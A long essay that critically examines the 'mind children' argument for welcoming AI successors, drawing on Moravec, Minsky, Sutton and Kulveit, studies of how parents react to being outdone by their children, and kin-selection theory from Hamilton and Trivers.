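# Evolutionary debunking of parents' acceptance of being surpassed by their children

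## The appeal to parents in arguments for AI successors

Parents often take pleasure in seeing a child outdo them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe AI systems that come to exceed humanity as its children, and hold that humanity should feel the same about them. One can reply with an evolutionary debunking argument that natural selection gave parents this attitude because it helped spread their genes, and would have done so whether or not the attitude was morally right. If so, the parental attitude may be a poor guide to how anyone should feel about other kinds of successors.

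An invented case illustrates the attitude. A violinist has played in a provincial orchestra for thirty years and has taught her son since he was five. At twenty-two he wins a place in a national orchestra that twice turned her down. He plays better than she ever did, and as a violinist she knows exactly how much better. She is delighted, and her delight seems to her the right response to the news, not a bias or a favour to him. Most people who heard the story would probably agree.

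### Moravec, Minsky and Sutton

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the comparison with machines its best-known form. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and likened the computers of his day to newborns in need of constant care. He explained the comparison more clearly in a later article, *The Universal Robot* (1991), where he argued that humans have two kinds of heredity, one through DNA and the other through example, language, books and lately machines. In his view, this cultural heredity already carries far more information than DNA, and fully intelligent robots could allow it to continue without biology. Because such machines learn human skills, share human goals and are shaped by human values, he argued, they "can be viewed as our children, the children of our minds".

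The blurb for Moravec's *Robot* (1999) adds something that passage lacks, a reason to be glad of being surpassed. Since the machines are our children, it says, "we will want them to outdistance us". Moravec himself came close to saying this. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave at 77, he said in 1999 that he could imagine no nobler role for the human race than to produce artificial offspring that surpass it as far as possible.

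Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up Moravec's phrase in a *Scientific American* essay, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). He answered the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." These children are in large part the parents themselves, since most of the essay describes people who turn themselves into machines. They swap worn-out organs for artificial ones, then extend their brains, and finally exchange every part of body and brain. Minsky thought it made little sense to talk of "us" and "them" when asking whether machines would replace us. When he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that lives were long enough already, and he found it worrying that so many were resigned to dying.

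Moravec expresses a similar reluctance throughout his work. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) wrote that the thought of being "grandly upstaged" by our artificial progeny is disappointing, since a long life loses much of its point if one spends it listening to superior machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. His remedy, which the 1991 article describes at length, was an operation in which a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, so that the patient can join in. The violinist wants no such remedy and is content to listen.

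Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial, error and reward), returned to the theme in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025. He thinks AI, or people augmented with it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it now is. He argues that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

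Sutton treats how to feel about this as a separate matter. To him it feels like a choice whether to say of AIs that "they are our offspring and we should be proud of them" or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He leans toward the first. He encouraged listeners to think positively, and he ranked the arrival of designed minds among the four great stages of the universe, after dust formed stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Still, his position is weaker than it looks when quoted out of context. If people can choose whether to count AIs as offspring, then merely saying that AIs are our offspring gives no reason for pride to someone who has chosen not to count them that way.

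### How current the view is

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to succeed humanity. An AI successor is an AI system, or a population of them, that takes over much of humanity's influence on the future. Many people who fear AI expect successors without being successionists.

Only a minority seems to hold this view, though it is a visible one. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher and critic of successionism, discussed it in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He thinks people who build AI while knowing the arguments about its dangers feel a strain and look for stories to relieve it. In his view, most settle for familiar ones, such as that it is better if the good side builds AI first. He calls successionist ideologies a "less common" outcome but gives no count of adherents. He expects such ideologies to grow from ready-made ideas, including the thought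 that AIs are our children and should naturally inherit the world, contempt for humanity, and talk of the inevitable march of progress.

*Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, by the science journalist Laura Spinney (*The Guardian*, May 2026), opens with a dinner in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload their minds instead. The story is hearsay from one guest, and uploading a mind is not the same as making way for a machine. But it suggests that people in the industry still use Moravec's vocabulary, which is nearly forty years old.

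### The argument in premises

Moravec, Minsky and Sutton each supply parts of an argument that none of the three writes out. Joined together, the parts give:

(1) Parents are right to welcome being surpassed by their children.

(2) AI successors stand to humanity in the relevant respects as children stand to parents.

(3) So humanity should welcome being surpassed by them.

Premise 1 is a moral claim, so a survey in which every parent claimed to be pleased would not establish it, since they might all be wrong to be pleased. It also needs a condition, which Patel pressed on Sutton. If we knew that the next generation of humans would be Nazis, we would be alarmed at handing them power, even though they would be fully our children. Patel drew a comparison with upbringing. Insisting that a daughter become chief executive of Intel would be overbearing, but parents reasonably try to give her values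 that would lead her to use power decently if she gets it. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to pass on, though he agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. On Patel's view, parents' acceptance of being surpassed depends on how their child has turned out. A defender of premise 1 can accept that, but must then show that AI successors would meet the same condition.

Premise 2 depends almost entirely on what counts as "relevant respects". AIs carry no human genes, but Moravec answered in 1991 that they would share our skills, goals and values. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and counts AIs as literal descendants. Sutton told Patel that AIs differ from children in that people make children without understanding how intelligence works, but will understand the minds they design and can therefore change them.

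Moravec has since lost some of his confidence on this point. Huxiu reports that he formed his picture of human parents and robot children when he expected programmers to write AI like other software and settle every nuance of its motives. Neural networks, which develop their own structure from data, do not allow that kind of control. He now thinks that we will have to make way for them regardless. One could reply that parents do not write their children's motives either, so the loss of control makes AIs more like children. Sutton seems to hold a similar view. Kulveit quotes him as saying that we guide and teach our children, that they grow into their own beings, and that AI will be no different. But parents who let go of a child can rely on its having a human brain and having grown up among people, and we have no such assurance with a neural network.

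### Surpassed, displaced and replaced

The argument's conclusion is about being surpassed, but writers on AI successors often also mean being displaced or replaced. One person surpasses another by exceeding them in ability, achievement or standing, and the person surpassed need not lose anything they already had. A violinist whose son plays better than she does can keep her place in the orchestra and her pupils. He would displace her if he deprived her of a role, resources or the power to decide, for example if her orchestra gave him her place. Replacement means that a person, or a whole kind, ceases to exist while the successor continues, as when the violinist dies and her son goes on playing.

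Moravec's forecasts contain all of these, and he moves between them without saying so. People who are upstaged by their clever progeny are surpassed. In *The Universal Robot* he also wrote that later robots "could replace human beings in every essential task", running the companies and doing the research while people live on Earth in a nature preserve that the machines subsidise from space. Here this counts as displacement, because the people are still alive. *Mind Children* ends in replacement, with humans as aged parents who quietly fade away. He also thought that robots might evolve in space and come back to destroy what remained of their biological ancestors. By Huxiu's account he did not long for that outcome, but it does not seem to have troubled him much.

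Parents usually accept being surpassed by their children, but they accept being displaced only on certain terms. A father may be happy to hand the family firm to his daughter when he is ready to retire, and much less happy if she takes it from him at fifty. Whether parents accept being replaced is harder to judge. In a sense they do, since nearly all would rather die before their children than after them, but that is a preference about the order of deaths. A violinist will die whether or not her son plays well, and nobody would expect her to welcome his success if it killed her.

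Moravec tried to close this gap in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions. He said that robots no more spell our extinction than a new generation of children spells the extinction of the adults. But the adults in his comparison all die, and the human species survives them because their children are human. Robots could at most carry on the culture. By 2026 he was defending his calm differently. He recalled a debate in Germany at which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described the prospect as, in effect, the genocide of biological humanity. Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts for ever. That is true, but it gives no reason to welcome humanity's end or bring it closer, just as the fact that everyone dies gives no reason to welcome or hasten a person's death.

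Kulveit uses parental feeling to argue against successionism. Most people want their children to inherit the future, he writes, and successionism denies them that. If the violinist's son never has a career because machines have taken over music, or never has children because there are no more humans, then what she was glad about is gone. Feelings about children can count against AI successors as well as for them, depending on whether the machines join the children or replace them. Even if both premises hold, the argument establishes only (3), and a successionist who wants humanity to give up its power or its existence needs further support.

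### Where the debunking challenge enters

The evolutionary challenge is aimed at the support for premise 1 and does not dispute premise 2. People mostly believe premise 1 because it seems obvious, as it does to the violinist. According to the challenge, evolution would make it seem obvious even if it were false.

The biological explanation is kin selection, which is natural selection for traits that help relatives who are likely to carry copies of the same genes. Parent and child have a relatedness of one half, which is the chance, above the population average, that they share a given gene by common descent. A gene that disposes parents to put an able child's prospects ahead of their own can therefore spread even if it does the parents some harm, provided it meets a condition called Hamilton's rule.

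In an evolutionary debunking argument, a belief is held to lack justification because it comes from selection pressures that do not track its truth. If selection would have made parents approve of being outdone by their children whatever the moral facts were, their approval is no evidence about those facts. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, a thermometer stuck at twenty degrees is no evidence that the room is at twenty degrees, though it may be.

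A successful challenge would therefore remove the support for premise 1 without showing that it is false. It would also leave unaffected any argument for AI successors that does not appeal to parents. Sutton offered one such argument when he invited Patel's listeners to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe, from which it should hardly matter whose children anyone is.

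No publication appears to have combined biologists' work on why parents invest in offspring with philosophers' work on debunking to challenge the parental analogy for AI. Kulveit's essay comes closest, though it deals with culture rather than genes. He asks why successionist ideas would spread and deliberately sets aside whether they are true. A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the ideas of those who expect doom. The commenter's objection also applies to genetic explanations. An explanation of where a belief came from does not undermine it until someone shows that the explanation is true and that the believer has no better grounds for the belief. For parents, the first step is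 to establish whether real mothers and fathers react as the violinist does.

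## How parents react when their children outdo them

The violinist is delighted by her son's success, and the argument for AI successors assumes that most parents would be. A well-known theory in social psychology gives some reason to doubt that assumption. According to the theory, other people's success hurts us most when they are close to us and do better than us at something we care about.

### Tesser's model

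The social psychologist Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model describes two ways in which another person's success can affect how we think of ourselves. In reflection, the success raises us by association, as when a man likes to mention that his cousin plays football for the national team. In comparison, it lowers us because we look worse beside the other person. Closeness strengthens both effects, and a stranger's success has little effect on us. Which effect is stronger depends on relevance, or how much the activity matters to our self-image. The man can enjoy his cousin's fame if he has never played football, but he will probably enjoy it less if he spent ten years trying to get into the same team. Tesser and Millar (1988) wrote in *Some effective consequences of social comparison and reflection processes* that when someone outperforms us at a highly relevant task, the threat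 is greater the closer that person is.

Schmutte and Ryff (1994), in *Success, Social Comparison, and Self-Assessment*, applied the model to parents. Few people are closer to us than our children, so a child who does better at something central to a parent's self-image should threaten the parent's self-esteem. The violinist is close to the worst case because her son has outdone her in her own profession. Schmutte and Ryff also reasoned that similarity increases closeness, so they expected mothers to react more strongly to comparisons with daughters, and fathers to comparisons with sons.

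### Better-adjusted children

Carol Ryff, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, and a larger team had put the question to parents. For *My Children and Me* (Ryff, Lee and colleagues, 1994), they interviewed 215 parents (114 mothers and 101 fathers), all from different families, whose average age was nearly 54. They found the parents by dialling random telephone numbers in one midwestern American county, and seven in ten of the eligible people agreed to take part. Each parent filled in questionnaires on depression and on six aspects of well-being, such as self-acceptance and a sense of purpose, and then described each of their children over 21.

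The interviewers asked about the children's attainment (education and occupation) and adjustment (happiness, self-confidence and relations with other people). They also asked parents to compare the child with themselves at the same age, on a scale from a lot worse to a lot better.

Parents of well-adjusted children had higher well-being. Children's adjustment predicted six of the seven outcomes for both mothers and fathers, while their attainment mattered less. But parents who saw their children as better adjusted than they had been themselves had lower well-being. The researchers had expected parents to feel even better if they thought their children were outdoing them, in keeping with the American dream. Comparisons of attainment had fewer links to well-being, and in some cases parents who rated the child above themselves had higher well-being.

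Schmutte and Ryff's paper is a second analysis of the same interviews, covering 291 sons and 251 daughters. On average, parents said their children had done better than they themselves had at the same age. The difference was clearest in education and work, where the average rating was about 7 on a scale with 6 meaning no difference and 10 as the maximum.

The table gives the share of the variation in parents' well-being that Schmutte and Ryff attributed to the comparison, after accounting for how well the child was doing. The ranges cover only the measures on which the comparison made a significant difference. Adjustment here excludes relationships, which have their own column.

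| Comparison | Education and work | Relationships | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers with daughters | 9% (depression only) | 4–17% | 5–26% |
| Mothers with sons | none | 5–11% | none |
| Fathers with daughters | none | 6–11% | 9–13% |
| Fathers with sons | none | 6–7% | none |

Where comparison with their children made a difference to how parents felt, those whose children came out ahead generally felt worse. But in education and work, the areas closest to what writers on AI mean by being surpassed, there was an effect only for mothers with daughters. In a further test, mothers whose daughters had outdone them in education and work were less self-accepting, while a son's success made no such difference. The mothers had less education and lower incomes than the fathers, but the sons and daughters had done about equally well. Schmutte and Ryff suggest that a daughter's career may have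 reminded her mother of chances she never had.

The fathers are harder to fit into Tesser's model. They were in their forties, fifties and early sixties, and presumably many of them took their work seriously. Yet being overtaken at work by a son or daughter made no detectable difference to them. Schmutte and Ryff suggest that in midlife men turn towards relationships and women towards achievement, so each sex minds comparison most in the area it turned to later. That could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

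### Mothers and their daughters' careers

Deborah Carr, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, studied 611 mothers of adult daughters, drawn from a long-running survey of people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. At 53 or 54, the women compared how well their daughter was doing at work with how well they had been doing at the same age. According to the University of Michigan's *Daughters more successful but less happy* (2001), about 64% said they had done worse or much worse than their daughter, 25% said equally well, and 11% said better.

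These judgements seem to have been fairly accurate, since they tracked objective differences between the mothers' and daughters' careers. They were unrelated to the mother's self-acceptance or to how well she and her daughter got on. Carr called this puzzling, because much research links unfavourable comparisons to lower well-being. The news agency UPI (2001) quoted her as saying that the daughters' greater success "did not take a toll on the women's self-esteem".

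To find out why, Carr turned to long interviews that 16 of the mothers had given at home when they were 58 or 59. Few of them attributed their daughter's success to the women's movement or to better opportunities, though they could easily have saved face by saying that they had never had the chance of a career themselves. Most credited the daughter's intelligence, ambition or hard work, and several belittled themselves as they did so. One said that her daughter had done everything she set her mind to, while she herself had just wanted to stay at home and raise babies.

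The same mothers thought their daughters had suffered a good deal for their success. They spoke of strained marriages, difficult stepchildren and stress, or of a daughter having no husband, and few thought their daughter's life was more desirable than their own had been. Carr suspects this was partly self-protection. Nearly 70% of the mothers in the survey had been working for pay at 35, so many had faced much the same strains. Yet in the interviews they played down their jobs and presented themselves as women who had put their children first.

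In Tesser's terms, the mothers were lowering the relevance of work. If a career was never important to a mother, her daughter's career doesn't threaten her, and she can enjoy the reflected success. On this reading, the mothers were at ease because they had come to see work in a way that made the comparison less painful. But this reading rests on 16 conversations, and some of the mothers may have been right that their daughters were having a hard time.

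### Education across Europe

The largest body of evidence comes from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people aged 50 and over. Schmitz and Hoffmann (2025) used its data in *Children's Upward Educational Mobility as a Booster for Parents' Subjective Well-Being* and found that parents were more satisfied with their lives if a child had more education than they did. Satisfaction was higher with each additional child who had surpassed them. The association was slightly stronger for parents with little education than for those with a mid-level education.

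SHARE's *Children's upward mobility is related to higher life satisfaction among parents* (2026) describes a study of some 80,000 parents in 27 countries, 54% of whom had at least one child more educated than themselves. The parents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and the analysis accounted for age, health, income, home ownership and country, among other things.

Schmitz and Hoffmann could not establish the reason for parents' reaction. Parents felt equally close to their children whether or not the children had surpassed them. Only 3% of parents had received €250 or more from their children in the past year, and about 13% had received practical help, with no great difference between the groups. The researchers favour pride as the explanation, but the survey did not measure it. They also mention the comfort of knowing that a well-educated child could help if things went wrong,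 which would be a self-interested reason for a parent to be pleased.

Part of the difference may be disappointment among parents whose children had less education than they did, because the comparison group combines these parents with those whose children had the same education. *Only as Happy as the Least Happy Child*, a study of 633 Americans aged 40 to 60 and their 1,384 grown children, gives this some support. Having one child with problems was associated with lower well-being in the parent, but having one successful child made no difference. Parents were better off only when they had several children with a high total of successes.

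### Why the surveys disagree

The American parents in Ryff's sample seem to have been hurt when their children outdid them, at least in adjustment, while the European parents seem to have been pleased. The results differ partly because the children were better at different things. A degree is clearly the child's own achievement, and a parent who left school at fifteen may never have thought of herself as a scholar. She would find it harder to tell herself that being happy and confident was never important to her.

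But there is also a problem of arithmetic. Let C be how well the child has done and P how well the parent had done at the same age, so that the gap between them is G = C − P. Suppose that a parent's well-being is

W = a + bC + cP + dG

Here a is a constant, b is the effect of having a child who does well, c is the effect of having done well oneself, and d is the effect of the gap itself. The coefficient that matters for the parental analogy is d, which is negative if being surpassed hurts and positive if it pleases. But any two of C, P and G fix the third, so researchers cannot use a survey to estimate b, c and d separately.

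Schmutte and Ryff entered the child's success into their analysis first and the comparison second. Among parents whose children have done equally well, a larger gap means the parent did worse when young, so the analysis measures d − c. Schmitz and Hoffmann give results for parents at a given level of education. Among these parents, a larger gap means the child has done better, so the results measure b + d.

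Even if parents did not care about the gap, so that d were zero, the results would still have opposite signs. Ryff's parents would look hurt, because people who had a bad start tend to be worse off later. The European parents would look pleased, because people like their children to do well.

The algebra is too simple for the American data, where parents rated the gap directly and their ratings may reflect something that subtraction would miss. It also doesn't explain one of Schmutte and Ryff's findings. A mother's start in life is the same whichever of her children she is thinking about, so if a bad start fully explained the pattern, a gap in attainment should go with low self-acceptance for both sons and daughters. It did so only for daughters, which looks like a reaction to the comparison itself.

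This difference is the one clear sign that a child's career can hurt a parent, but it is not strong evidence. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in mothers' self-acceptance, and it was one of many that Schmutte and Ryff tested. They also treated each child as a separate case, even when several had the same mother, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Carr asked more than five times as many mothers about the same area of life and found no link with self-acceptance.

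Low mood may also cause a parent's unfavourable comparison rather than result from it. A depressed father may judge his own youth harshly and so conclude that his children have done better. Schmutte and Ryff looked into something close to this. About a year after the first interviews, the team asked the parents' spouses about the children and got similar descriptions, even when the spouse's own state of mind was quite different. This suggests that mood did not distort the parents' view of their children, but it does not show whether mood distorted their view of their own youth, which is the other half of the comparison.

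All these studies rely on what parents say, and parents know they are supposed to be proud. This is most worrying in Carr's interviews, where a mother talked about her daughter to a visitor in her living room. It is less of a problem in the European survey, which asked people only how satisfied they were with their lives, so few of them were probably trying to sound like good parents.

### Pride, and the child as part of the self

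A parent might escape Tesser's threat altogether if she did not see her child as a separate person to measure herself against. In *The family ties that protect*, Thai, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested something like this in experiments with parents of children aged 18 or under. After recalling occasions when their child had done worse than someone else, the parents tended to rate the activity as less important and the child as less responsible for the result, as people often do to explain away their own defeats. They did this whether or not they had described the child as a large part of who they were. Undergraduates did the same for their mothers, but only if they felt a strong overlap with them, and did not do it for their fathers.

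These experiments compared the child with outsiders, not with the parent, so they do not directly test how parents react when their child outdoes them. But they suggest a reason why a parent might not mind. If I experience my daughter's defeats as my own, I may also experience her victories as my own, including her victories over me.

The mothers Carr describes do not fit very well with the idea that parents feel their children's success as their own. By Carr's account these mothers were protecting themselves, which they would not have needed to do if they had felt that way about their daughters' careers. Perhaps the same mother reacts in both ways, boasting to her neighbours about her daughter's two degrees and also telling herself that degrees are not everything.

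Parents' pride, at least, is well documented. In *Feeling Pride and Awe in Parenthood*, Chee, Shimshock and Le (2025) studied it alongside awe, or wonder and amazement at one's child. The 505 parents they surveyed averaged 6.1 out of 7 for pride, and prouder parents were more satisfied with life and had fewer negative feelings. In a second study of 130 parents over about three months, those who were prouder at one measurement had become more satisfied with life by the next.

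Chee and colleagues' third study was an experiment, which is better evidence of cause. They asked 261 parents to write about an ordinary experience with their child and then, in varying order, about a time when the child's success had given them a sense of achievement and a time when they had felt awe. Satisfaction averaged 5.7 out of 7 for the ordinary experience and 6.0 for the proud one. Proud moments often inspire awe as well, and once the researchers allowed for that, pride reduced negative feelings but no longer clearly raised satisfaction.

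In 42% of the parents' proud memories, the child had shown talent at school, in sport or in art. In 21% the child had grown up a little, and in 20% the child had been determined or resilient. Outdoing the parent was not among the themes, unsurprisingly, since the children were eight years old on average. A father who is proud that his daughter won a swimming race has watched her beat other people's children. He might be just as proud when she first beats him, but the study did not examine that situation.

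Chee and colleagues also describe pride, even pride in someone else, as an emotion that draws attention to oneself and makes one feel larger. If so, a parent's pleasure in a child's success is partly generous and partly what Tesser called reflection, in which people feel better about themselves because someone close to them has succeeded.

### How much ease there is to explain

The parents in these studies gave up very little when their children did well. None lost a job, a house or a say in anything as a result. Ryff's team and Carr both asked parents to compare their children with themselves at the same age, so a surgeon of 54 might say that her daughter of 29 is well ahead of her and still be far more senior. In the European survey, parents without a degree lost nothing when their child earned one. Parents who hand over a business to an heir come closer to a real loss, and claims about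 them need separate evidence.

How parents feel about being surpassed can also differ from whether they approve of it. A mother may lie awake thinking about the career she did not have and still be quite sure it is good that her daughter has one. Her approval is, if anything, more striking because it goes against her feelings. None of the surveys here asked parents whether they approved.

The studies also didn't compare parents' reactions to their children's success with their reactions to other people's. To show that parents are unusually tolerant of being outdone by their own children, researchers would need to know how the same parents feel when a sister, a neighbour or a younger colleague overtakes them. Without that comparison, the mothers in Carr's study might just be good-natured women who would have taken anyone's success well.

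Parents still show some ease about being surpassed, mainly in education and work. Parents in both American samples generally thought that their children had surpassed them there, and Carr's mothers and Ryff's fathers showed no sign of being worse off for it. Tesser's model implies that they should often have minded, since few people are closer to them than their children and most of them had spent decades at work. This is a real puzzle, though a smaller one than the violinist's unmixed delight would suggest. The findings on adjustment are a reason not to assume the same ease about everything a child might do better.

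Natural selection is one possible explanation for why a parent is pleased when her child outdoes her. She might also be pleased because she takes some credit for how the child turned out, because her society encourages it, or because she expects to need help when she is old. These explanations could all be partly true. An evolutionary explanation has to account for something the others don't, or else explain why parents think and feel in these ways in the first place.

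## What kin selection predicts about giving way to offspring

The evolutionary explanation of parents' ease at being surpassed starts by comparing how much an action adds to a relative's reproduction with how much it reduces the actor's own. It predicts that parents will be less generous than the violinist, because selection should favour those who give way to their children in some circumstances and resist them in others.

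### Hamilton's rule

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, William Hamilton (1964) wanted to explain how animals could evolve behaviour that lowers their own reproduction. Mathematical models at the time allowed for little social behaviour beyond mating and parental care. Hamilton worked out how much a relative must gain before a gene for helping it can spread, given that the helper reproduces less.

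Biologists now write the condition as

rb > c

where b is what the relative gains, c is what the helper loses, and r is the relatedness between them. Both b and c are amounts of reproductive success, which one can think of as offspring raised to adulthood. Money, health and rank count only so far as they change that number.

Hamilton wrote the rule as a ratio, in which the gain divided by the loss must exceed 1/r. In a letter a year earlier, he had given the figure for brothers and sisters, who must gain more than twice what the helper loses. First cousins must gain more than eight times the helper's loss. Steven Frank (2013) describes how biologists later refined Hamilton's measure of relatedness, but it remains one half for a parent and child unless there is inbreeding.

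For a parent, the one half comes from weighing a benefit in grandchildren against a cost in children. A grandchild carries a quarter of its grandmother's genes and a child carries half, as The Conversation's *Menopause as a consequence of family conflict* explains, so a mother needs two extra grandchildren to make up for each child she forgoes. If she forgoes c children so that her daughter can have b more, she passes on more of her genes when b/4 > c/2, which is the same as b/2 > c.

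Kin selection also limits selfishness. According to Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, selection favours taking something from a relative only if the taker gains at least r times what the relative loses, where r is their relatedness. Relatedness makes the parent somewhat generous and the child somewhat restrained, but their interests still differ.

Hamilton thought the tie between parent and offspring was special only in being close and rather one-sided. Full siblings are just as closely related, so if parents accept being surpassed more readily than siblings do, the reason must lie in what each stands to gain and lose. Siblings often want the same things from the same parents at the same time of life.

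### What counts as a cost

Robert Trivers (1972), in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, described more exactly what a parent gives up. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving, and so of reproducing, but reduces the parent's ability to invest in others. The investment is measured by that reduction. An animal that drives off a predator may use very little energy, but its investment is large if it was likely to die in the attempt. A large investment may also do the offspring little good.

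By this measure, the violinist invested in her son if the evenings she spent teaching him left her less able to have or raise other children. His success at the audition was not a further investment, because it took nothing from her. With c at zero, rb exceeds c whenever the son gains anything. Selection would favour a mother who helped him over one who wasted effort holding him back.

Hamilton's rule has no term for whether the child ends up above or below the parent, so being surpassed matters only if it changes b or c. The theory therefore gives parents no reason to mind being surpassed as such, which fits the ease of Carr's mothers and Ryff's fathers, but no reason to prefer it either. Ten extra units of reproductive success count the same whether the son who gains them is clumsy or brilliant. Parents have something to resist only when the child's gain reduces their own reproductive success,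 as it does when the child displaces them.

### A worked example

Suppose a widowed farmer has a grown daughter and a farm that can support only one household. Let ten units stand for one child raised to adulthood. If he hands over the farm, his daughter will raise one more child than she otherwise would, so b = 10. He may remarry, and without the farm he will have fewer children with his new wife. That loss is c.

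If the farm is worth 10 to the daughter and c to her father, selection favours a father who hands it over when ½ × 10 > c, or c < 5. It favours a daughter who takes the farm when 10 > ½ × c, or c < 20. Father and daughter therefore agree that she should have the farm when c is below 5 and that he should keep it when c is above 20. Between 5 and 20 their interests conflict, and selection favours a father who holds on and a daughter who tries to get the farm anyway.

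These figures assume that only the father bears the cost. The children he might still have would be his daughter's half-siblings, and her dead mother loses nothing if he never has them. If her mother were alive and the couple would otherwise have had those children together, both parents would lose c. The daughter is related to each of them by one half, so ½c would count twice for her, and selection would favour her taking the farm only if c were below 10. The father's limit would stay at 5, because he is not related to his wife.

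Trivers analysed a different case in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), where caring for one offspring reduces the parent's ability to raise others. A mother mammal who goes on suckling one infant delays the next. As the infant grows, it benefits less from the milk, and feeding it becomes a greater burden on her. She is equally related to all her young, so selection favours weaning the infant once it gains less than its siblings lose. But the infant is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so selection favours an infant that keeps demanding milk until its siblings lose twice what it gains. Between these two points, the mother refuses and the infant protests. Trivers treated the young as having interests of their own, whereas biologists had tended to treat them as passive recipients of care.

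The table gives the limits on the cost when the child gains 10. When siblings bear the cost, it is the loss to their own reproduction.

| Who bears the cost | Selection favours a parent who gives way below | Selection favours a child who takes below |
|---|---|---|
| This parent alone | 5 | 20 |
| Both parents, through children they would have had together | 5 | 10 |
| The parent's other offspring, if full siblings of the child | 10 | 20 |
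| The parent's other offspring, if half-siblings of the child | 10 | 40 |

The conflict never disappears, but it is greater when half-siblings are involved. Moya and Sear (2014), in *Intergenerational conflicts may help explain parental absence effects on reproductive timing*, use similar reasoning to suggest why people who grow up without one parent often have children early. Any later siblings will probably be half-siblings, so a girl has less to gain from helping raise them and more reason to start a family herself.

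Selection should not produce parents who gladly give way however much they lose by it. Suppose that yielding to a daughter makes a father lose 2 half the time and 8 the other half, while her gain is always worth 5 to him. A father who always yields gains 3 as often as he loses 3, so on average he does no better than one who never yields. A father who yields only when the loss is 2 gains 1.5 on average. Genes for yielding selectively would therefore spread at the expense of genes for always or never yielding, provided that fathers had some way to tell small losses from large ones.

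These limits do not show who will end up with the farm. According to *Parent offspring conflict and manipulation*, the biologist Richard Alexander argued, also in 1974, that parents would win their conflicts with offspring. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had yielded so few testable predictions. He placed more hope in models of how such conflicts end than in models of how far they could go. This uncertainty about outcomes makes it hard to infer parents' attitudes from their behaviour, because a father who gives up his farm may have been willing or may have lost the conflict.

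### Why yielding should become easier with age

Hamilton noticed that this sort of accounting leaves out reproductive value, which is the contribution that an individual of a given age will make, on average, to future generations from then on. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had discussed whether a gene that made people risk their lives to save a drowning child could spread. But he had not asked whether an adult's death or a child's matters more genetically, which depends on their reproductive value. A woman's reproductive value is highest around the start of adult life and falls to zero by menopause, apart from what she can do for her relatives.

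Suppose that losing the farm would reduce the number of children the father could still expect by two-fifths, whatever his age. At 45 he might expect two more children, or 20 units, so c is 8 and selection favours keeping the farm. At 60 he might expect half a child on average, or 5 units, so c is 2 and selection favours handing it over. A woman past menopause can have no more children, so she should yield more readily than a man of the same age who could still become a father.

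Hamilton expected the behaviour of an animal that has finished reproducing to be "entirely altruistic", even towards distant relatives, because it can do nothing more for its own reproduction. His evidence was the zoologist A. D. Blest's finding that, among the moths Blest studied, the camouflaged species died soon after breeding and the brightly coloured ones lived on. When a bird finds a camouflaged moth, it learns to spot others like it, so a moth that stays alive after breeding endangers its neighbours. A foul-tasting moth with warning colours protects its neighbours by staying alive, because a bird that tries it learns to leave the others alone.

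Human parents have more to weigh up than moths do. A grandmother who gives her house to one of her three children deprives the other two of it, so Trivers's limits still apply to her even if she can have no more children. Her children also age. If the farmer waits until he is 75, his daughter may be past fifty, and the farm will do more for her children than for her. Hamilton also thought that selection on behaviour after an animal's last offspring is generally weak. Parents should therefore become readier to yield as they age, but the theory gives little reason to expect a sharp change.

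### Which generation gives way

Menopause is the clearest biological case of an older generation standing aside. In populations without modern birth control, women typically have their last child at about 38, reach menopause about ten years later, and can then expect about twenty more years of active life. Johnstone and Cant (2010) point out in *The evolution of menopause in cetaceans and humans* that this is unusual, because in most species that raise their young cooperatively, young adults put off breeding and help their elders, often their own parents. If relatedness between parents and offspring were enough to make the old give way, the old should do so in all these species.

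Johnstone and Cant trace the difference to which sex leaves home. If young women join their husbands' families, as the two biologists think was common among our ancestors, a new wife starts out unrelated to the people around her. Her mother-in-law's next baby would carry none of her genes by recent descent, so she has no genetic reason to hold back from having children for its sake. Her mother-in-law has a reason to hold back, because the young wife's baby carries a quarter of the older woman's genes. As a woman's sons grow up and stay, she becomes more closely related to those around her, and selection favours helping more strongly. In most social mammals the sons leave instead, so a female's relatedness to her group falls as she ages, and younger females have more reason to help than older ones.

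In killer whales, a different family structure leads to much the same result. Both sexes stay in the family group and mate outside it, so a female begins life without her father nearby and later has her sons around her. *Reproductive Conflict and the Evolution of Menopause in Killer Whales* (Croft, Johnstone and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that females become more closely related to their group with age. It also found that when a mother and daughter breed at the same time, the mother's reproduction suffers more. *Postreproductive killer whale grandmothers improve the survival of their grandoffspring* (2019) reports that grandmothers who have stopped breeding improve their grandcalves' survival more than those who still breed.

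But elephant grandmothers help too, and they keep breeding to the end of their lives. *The evolution of menopause in toothed whales* (2024) gives two conditions for older females to give way by stopping early, that they can do a great deal for their relatives and that breeding late has a fitness cost. In Hamilton's rule, b is large if a grandmother is useful, and c is small if her own late calves would often die anyway, because she gives up little by not having them.

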